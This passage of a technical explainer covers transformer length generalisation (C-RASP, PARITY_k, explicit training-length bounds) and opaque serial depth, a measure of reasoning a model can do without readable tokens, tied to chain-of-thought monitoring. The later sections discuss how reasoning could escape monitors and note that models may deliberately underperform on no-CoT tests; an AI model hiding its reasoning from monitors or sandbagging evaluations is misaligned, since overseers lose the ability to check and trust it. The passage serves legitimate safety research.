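The theorem also doesn't imply that training must fail on tasks outside C-RASP, so it is compatible with the successful step from 30-digit to 60-digit addition. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why failure is still likely. A transformer can represent such a task at any given length, but longer inputs need a larger model or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, it will tend to find one that is only large enough for the training lengths.

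*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, for tasks whose vocabulary grows with the input. C*-RASP has a similar guarantee, again for an idealised learner.

### PARITY with at most 50 a's

Later work also found a problem with using C-RASP membership as a yes-or-no test. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider PARITY_k, the set of strings whose number of a's is even and at most k. Every PARITY_k has a C-RASP program, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The theorem therefore predicts that transformers eventually generalise on PARITY_50, but in experiments they don't.

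PARITY_50, which caps the number of a's, has a C-RASP program, while PARITY has none. The two languages are identical on strings of up to 50 symbols, so a network trained on those strings gets the same data for both. The cap therefore puts the task in C-RASP without making it any easier to learn from short strings, and the finiteness objection applies to this smaller class too.

Zetzsche and colleagues therefore consider the program's size as well as whether one exists. They compare PARITY_k with COUNT_k, which asks whether a string has more than k a's. The program for COUNT_k makes a single comparison with k, so it only has to store k's digits and its size is about log k. The program for PARITY_k lists every allowed even number, so its size grows in proportion to k. They prove that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in program size. That number is therefore at most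 polynomial in k for COUNT_k, but could be exponential in k for PARITY_k.

In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalised almost perfectly on COUNT_k and failed on PARITY_k at moderate k. This fits their theory, but the theory doesn't fully explain the failure because, as they acknowledge, an exponential upper bound doesn't prove that training needs exponentially many strings. They do prove that PARITY_k has no program of size log k in the two restricted versions of C-RASP they study.

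### How long do the training strings have to be?

In 2025, Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li proposed replacing the unknown N₀ with a computable length. Given a limit on program size, they look for a length N such that if two programs within the limit agree on all strings of up to N symbols, they agree on every string. A learner that has seen the correct answers for all strings up to that length can then rule out every wrong program within the limit. They found such lengths for one-layer C-RASP programs and for a restricted type of two-layer program.

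Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP programs in general, even with only two layers. Their proof builds on one that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, which showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation with whole-number unknowns has a solution. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

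The difficult part is multiplication, because C-RASP can only add and compare counts. To represent 3 × 2 = 6, they use a string like

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY,

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks that at every y there have been exactly as many more z's than Z's as there are x's, and that at every Y the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. This forces every block to have three z's or three Z's, so the number of z's must be the product of the other two counts.

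If we could compute the length N, we could run the program on every string of up to N symbols. If it rejected them all, it would agree with the program that always rejects, so it would reject every longer string too and the equation would have no solution. We could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, which is impossible.

The result applies to transformers that keep a fixed number of bits outside attention but use about log n bits within it, since these are equivalent to C-RASP. For any given program size there are only finitely many programs, so a sufficient length exists. But there can be no general formula for it, because in the worst case the necessary length grows faster with program size than any function a computer can calculate. For a simple task, a short length may be enough.

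If precision is also fixed within attention, the bound becomes computable. Yang and colleagues prove that a length exponential in the size of the network is enough, and that some networks require it. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's. If p is 17, this network answers no on every string shorter than 131,072 symbols, so no amount of training on those strings could distinguish it from a network that always answers no.

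The type of attention matters too. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with unique hard attention, where each head attends to a single position. Even at fixed precision, small networks of this kind can count up to 2^(2^N), where N is a measure of the network's size. The length of the shortest string that such a network accepts can therefore be doubly exponential in the network's size. The number 2^(2^N) already exceeds 4 billion at N = 5, although the theorem's constants affect where this growth begins.

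### A bound of 45 symbols

In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, published an explicit bound for fixed-precision softmax transformers of any depth. Their networks have no position vectors, and each position attends only to earlier ones. If a trained network and a correct one give the same outputs on all strings of up to C symbols, they give the same outputs on every string. C is the smaller of two numbers:

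C₀ = r(L₁D₁F^(d₁+1) + L₂D₂F^(d₂+1)) + 1

C₁ = (rL₁ + s)! / ((rL₁)! · s!)

Here s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, F is the number of values the number format can represent, L is the number of layers, D is the width, and d is the width of each head. Subscript 1 refers to the trained network and subscript 2 to the correct one, which is no larger. The constant r, which depends on the number format, is one more than the number of copies of a positive value that a sum can hold before it is certain to overflow to infinity.

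In a format with only the whole numbers from −3 to 3 and plus and minus infinity, adding four 1s overflows, so r = 4. For two-layer networks and an alphabet of two symbols, C₁ = 10!/(8! · 2!) = 45. If both networks have one head of width 4, C₀ is about 3.8 million, so the bound is 45.

The proof combines the two networks into one finite automaton that detects disagreements. At this precision, a network can register that something occurred at an earlier position, and later symbols can't undo it. The automaton therefore never returns to a state it has left, and it can change state at most C times. Every symbol in the shortest string on which the networks disagree must change the state, since deleting a symbol that didn't would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. The shortest such string therefore has at most C symbols.

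There are still about 70 trillion strings of up to 45 symbols. Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random samples, which requires longer strings. In the same example, if the trained network is wrong on at most 1% of all strings of up to 141 symbols, it is wrong on less than 3% of strings up to any greater length.

The bound grows quickly:

| Change to the example | Symbols needed |
|---|---|
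| none | 45 |
| 32 layers instead of 2 | 8,385 |
| 26 symbols instead of 2 | about 3.8 million |
| 16-bit half-precision numbers | about 2.4 × 10^24 |

With 26 symbols, C₁ is about 18 million, so the bound is C₀, which doesn't depend on the alphabet. For half precision, r is about 1.1 trillion, because the smallest positive number is tiny compared with the largest. Henry and colleagues say this is why they can't yet give realistic numbers for specific models. The theorem also assumes that a growing sum eventually overflows, but on real hardware a running total can stop growing, as it does at 256 in bfloat16.

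The theory's general predictions were tested on transformers with ordinary 32-bit numbers and standard training. One task was to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. A string needs at least 15 letters to contain them all, and a random string needs about 50 on average, so a training set of short random strings has almost no positive examples. As predicted, using longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed. More complex tasks required longer strings and more of them, while the network's size mattered little.

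### What can happen beyond the training lengths?

Suppose a model is right on every input of up to 50 tokens. On longer inputs, it may stay right, it may fail at a length that a theorem predicts, or the theorem may not determine what it does.

Only a bound like Henry and colleagues' can prove that the model will stay correct. For the tiny network above, perfect answers on inputs of up to 50 symbols would be enough if some network of the same size or smaller does the task correctly, since 50 is more than 45. For models of practical size, the best evidence is a short C-RASP program for the task plus tests on longer inputs. Even then, success tends to be partial. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalised from 50 tokens to 150 or from 40 to 500, but they say performance "inevitably degrades" at long enough lengths.

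To predict where a model will fail, we need a theorem with explicit constants. Henry and colleagues' proof gives such constants for the tiny network on PARITY. On a string of a's, the network's state can change at most rL = 8 times, and once an a leaves the state unchanged, so does every later a. So the network must give the same answer after nine a's as after ten, and one of those answers is wrong. With half-precision numbers, the same argument guarantees an error only after about 2.2 trillion symbols, so we can't use it to predict failures within a real context window.

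In most other cases the theorem doesn't predict how the trained model will behave. A task may have a C-RASP program, but if N₀ is unknown, we can't tell whether training on inputs of up to 50 tokens was enough. The TC0 bound doesn't give the input length at which a model will fail, and for tasks inside TC0 it doesn't imply that the model will fail at all.

When a model fails on longer inputs, two experiments help show whether the architecture or the training is responsible. The first is to train the same architecture on longer inputs. If the model then handles the length at which it used to fail, the architecture wasn't the limit at that length. The addition experiment suggests this explanation, since training on more digits helped and adding parameters didn't. The second is to change the precision, the number of layers or the position scheme. If only these changes move the point of failure,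 a limit of the architecture becomes more plausible.

The other experiment is to train several copies from different random initial weights. If they all get the training lengths right but give different answers on longer inputs, the training data didn't determine the rule, and we can't work out from any theorem about the architecture which rule a particular copy has learned. Yang and colleagues note that length generalisation is often sensitive to details such as the initial weights and the learning rate.

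## How much serial computation fits in one forward pass of a specified model?

The TC0 upper bounds imply that the depth of a transformer's circuit doesn't grow with its input, but they give no useful figure for the depth of any particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated such figures in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measured opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform without producing anything people can read. For Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, they found that one forward pass at full context length takes at most 4,490 simple operations in a row.

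### Why long reasoning has to pass through written tokens

The measure formalises an argument from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In a transformer, information moves from each layer to the next and from earlier positions to later ones. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it in the next forward pass. Reasoning with too many dependent steps for one forward pass must therefore go through written tokens at some point.

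Korbak and colleagues are interested in this limit because people can monitor what a model writes. If the most dangerous plans take long reasoning, a model can't carry them out without putting some of that reasoning into its chain of thought. They distinguish this need from a tendency to think out loud, which training could remove. They also note that people may not understand the tokens, and that the tokens may not include the incriminating part of the reasoning.

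The argument applies to "sufficiently long" reasoning, so its force depends on how much serial computation a model can do in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by circuit depth. Counting layers would give a rough answer, but it is unclear what counts as a layer in an unfamiliar design, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a matrix multiplication.

### Counting operations along the longest path

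In their circuits, each wire carries a number instead of a bit. There are two kinds of gate, and each adds 1 to the depth:

- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum
- a function of one number made up of analytic pieces (smooth pieces that a power series can describe), such as the exponential or relu.

Unlike the gates in TC0, these have at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes a tree with ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels.

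A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size polynomial in S, the network's number of parameters. Its opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that someone has marked as interpretable by people. In an ordinary language model, these points are the input tokens and the tokens it writes. If Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens, the whole computation may be up to 4.49 million operations deep, but its opaque serial depth is still at most 4,490.

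Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound. They take the network's operations as they are, replace every long sum with a tree, and count the gates along the longest path. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up the products | relu | Depth |
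|---|---|---|---|---|
| first hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| total | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input. The other two sums have four terms each, so they take two levels of addition.

The true depth of this network is at most 1. It has no bias terms, so doubling the input always doubles the output, and its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. The definition allows a piecewise analytic function of one number, such as this one, as a single gate. Networks with many inputs are harder to reduce to a single gate, but the example shows that the bound can be far above the true depth.

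### The bounds for Gemma 3

For the four Gemma 3 models, the bounds depend on the number of tokens T as follows:

| Model | Layers | Bound for T tokens | Bound at full context | Share due to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 2.7% |
| 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 2.7% |
| 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 3.1% |
| 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 2.9% |

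The full context is 32,768 tokens for the smallest model and about 128,000 for the others. Input length matters little partly because most layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers have a 512-token window. The other four each sum over the whole context twice, once for the softmax denominator and once for the weighted values, so doubling the context adds only eight levels.

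Most of the depth comes from the number of layers and the width of the vectors. A layer of the 1B model with a 512-token window has a depth of 169. Normalisation steps account for 82 of those levels, because each step has to sum the squares of a vector's entries before it can rescale the vector.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates bounds automatically. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones, partly because it doesn't merge some operations that could be merged. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, the program gives a bound of 4,096. It gives 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest from this that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth, but that model has only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, so the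 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

### Polynomial in what?

The definition limits circuit size to exclude lookup tables, but "polynomial in S" restricts size only when S can grow. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token takes 18 bits and a full-length input of 32,768 tokens has 589,824 bits. A lookup table for all such inputs needs about 2^589,824 rows. Because the model has about a billion parameters, this is less than S^20,000, which is a polynomial in S.

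For a single network, the condition excludes no circuits. For it to exclude any, we would need a rule that specifies a network for every S, and the four sizes of Gemma 3 don't provide one. The measure was meant to describe one model, but its definition requires a family of models, as the theorems about transformer families do.

The published upper bounds don't depend on how we resolve this. The circuit behind the figure of 4,490 follows the model's own operations and has roughly 10^14 gates, well under S² = 10^18. At full context, the lookup table is deeper than this circuit, because combining its rows two at a time takes 589,824 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason the size condition matters little for current transformers. On inputs of fewer than about 240 tokens, however, the table would be shallower than the model's own circuit. There might also be enormous circuits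 that aren't tables and are much shallower at full context, and it's unclear from the definition whether they count.

A limit on size wouldn't be enough without a limit on precision. With unlimited precision, a circuit could scale each token by a different power of 262,144 and add the results, packing the whole input into one number as the trick with prime fractions did. A single gate with enough pieces could then map that number to any desired answer. With 32,768 tokens, this takes 17 levels and 65,536 gates, whatever the function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out this construction by assuming that every number has the same fixed precision.

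### A limit of 10^26 gates

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaces the polynomial limit on circuit size with a fixed limit of 10^26 gates. Each gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. Sheffield and colleagues chose a fixed limit because a polynomial one would require a family of networks with more and more parameters.

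Unlike the polynomial condition, this limit of 10^26 gates rules out most functions of nine tokens from Gemma's vocabulary, because that many gates can't store all the answers. It does allow every function of eight tokens. Eight tokens have 144 bits, and one gate can hold a lookup table for 64 bits of input. The other 80 bits have about 10^24 combinations, and each combination needs only a few gates.

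The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. Sheffield and colleagues think it is about a million times larger than current frontier models need, and that other reasonable limits would give about the same depths. They rely on the common belief among complexity theorists that a modest increase in width doesn't generally reduce the required depth by much. This is plausible, but it is another unproved assumption about circuits.

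Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. It uses three savings:

- **Packing.** Gemma's values have 16 bits, so two of them fit on one 32-bit wire.
- **Fusing.** One gate can multiply several values by fixed weights and add the results.
- **Parallel work.** Most of the normalisation can happen at the same time as the multiplication by a weight matrix, with the rescaling applied afterwards.

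With packing and fusing, multiplying a vector of 1,152 numbers by a weight matrix takes 10 levels instead of 12. All three savings reduce a layer with a 512-token window from 169 levels to 73, and a layer that attends to the full context from 181 to 79. Choosing the output token takes another 32 levels, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Both calculations are for the same model, so a depth is hard to interpret without knowing which gates the researchers allowed and how hard they looked for a shallow circuit. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way. They quote a statement roughly like this from OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth.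 GPT-4's architecture isn't public either, so readers can't calculate a depth from this ratio.

### Which steps can people read?

Both definitions depend on which intermediate results count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can use them to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether training encouraged them to resemble human text. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply before training starts. They count written tokens as interpretable if the model learned their meanings from human-understandable data and nobody has modified the model to use them as a different kind of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

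This choice can change the result far more than packing and fusing do. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) applies the measure to DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text by revising many tokens over a series of steps. At 256,000 tokens, the bound is 23,571 if people can interpret what passes from one step to the next, and 608,016 if they can't. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a bound of 21,235. Redwood Research classifies DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth because its steps also pass on continuous values that were never tied to human language.

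Some proposed designs feed a model's final internal vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If people can't interpret those vectors, 1,000 such steps make the opaque serial depth 1,000 times that of a single forward pass. An error of a factor of two or three in the bound hardly matters for a change that large, so the measure is much more useful for detecting such changes than for comparing two ordinary transformers.

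### How deep is the model really?

The minimum depth for Gemma 3 1B could be much lower than 1,954. The output of a depth-k circuit with two-input gates can depend on at most 2^k inputs, so a model whose answer can depend on all 32,768 tokens needs a depth of at least 15. Raising that lower bound would require proving that a specific function has no shallow circuit, which circuit theorists find very hard.

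The calculated bound also doesn't depend on the trained weights, because the program uses only the architecture. If we set every weight to zero, the model computes a constant function, but its bound is unchanged. The minimum in the formal definition does depend on the weights, since it concerns the function they compute, but nobody can calculate it for a real model.

Even the true depth might not measure how much reasoning the model does, because each level in the circuit is a very small step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200 on the longest path. Yet each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. If the procedures were counted as adding no levels, the longest path would be 25%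 shorter.

Conversely, some tasks that are hard for transformers need very little depth in this kind of circuit. Combining rearrangements of five objects is associative, so a tree can combine them in pairs to track the objects. Each level of the tree has a depth of 1, so a depth of 17 is enough for 131,072 rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer construction uses four layers per level, and four layers of Gemma 3 1B have a depth of 676 in the original calculation. A bound of 4,490, or even 100, therefore can't show that a model has to write out intermediate steps to track the objects.

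To prove that a task requires a chain of thought, we would need to know that the task's minimum depth is greater than the model's upper bound of 4,490 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in environments with random outcomes as a task that probably has no circuits of logarithmic depth. But that claim is asymptotic and rests on a conjecture. It doesn't give a minimum depth for a planning problem of a given size, so we can't tell how large the problem must be before it needs more than 4,490 levels.

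### Testing models without a chain of thought

Researchers can also make a model answer immediately and see which problems it gets right. They can express the result as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026), cited by Sheffield and colleagues, estimates such horizons for frontier models. Redwood Research has proposed that companies build a dataset to measure what their models can do without a chain of thought, and compare the results with the models' overall abilities.

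A test of this kind depends on the trained weights, which the depth calculation ignores. If a model reliably solves new problems without writing anything first, one forward pass is enough for them. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Sheffield and colleagues warn, a model may not try hard to find the answer when it has to respond at once, or may deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems could bring out its full ability, but could also teach it something new. No standard procedure avoids both errors, and nobody can run the test before the model exists.

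A time horizon also can't be converted into a number of serial steps. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes with pencil and paper, but a circuit can compute all the partial products at once and add them in a shallow tree. A model that learned to do this would get a longer time horizon without doing much serial reasoning.
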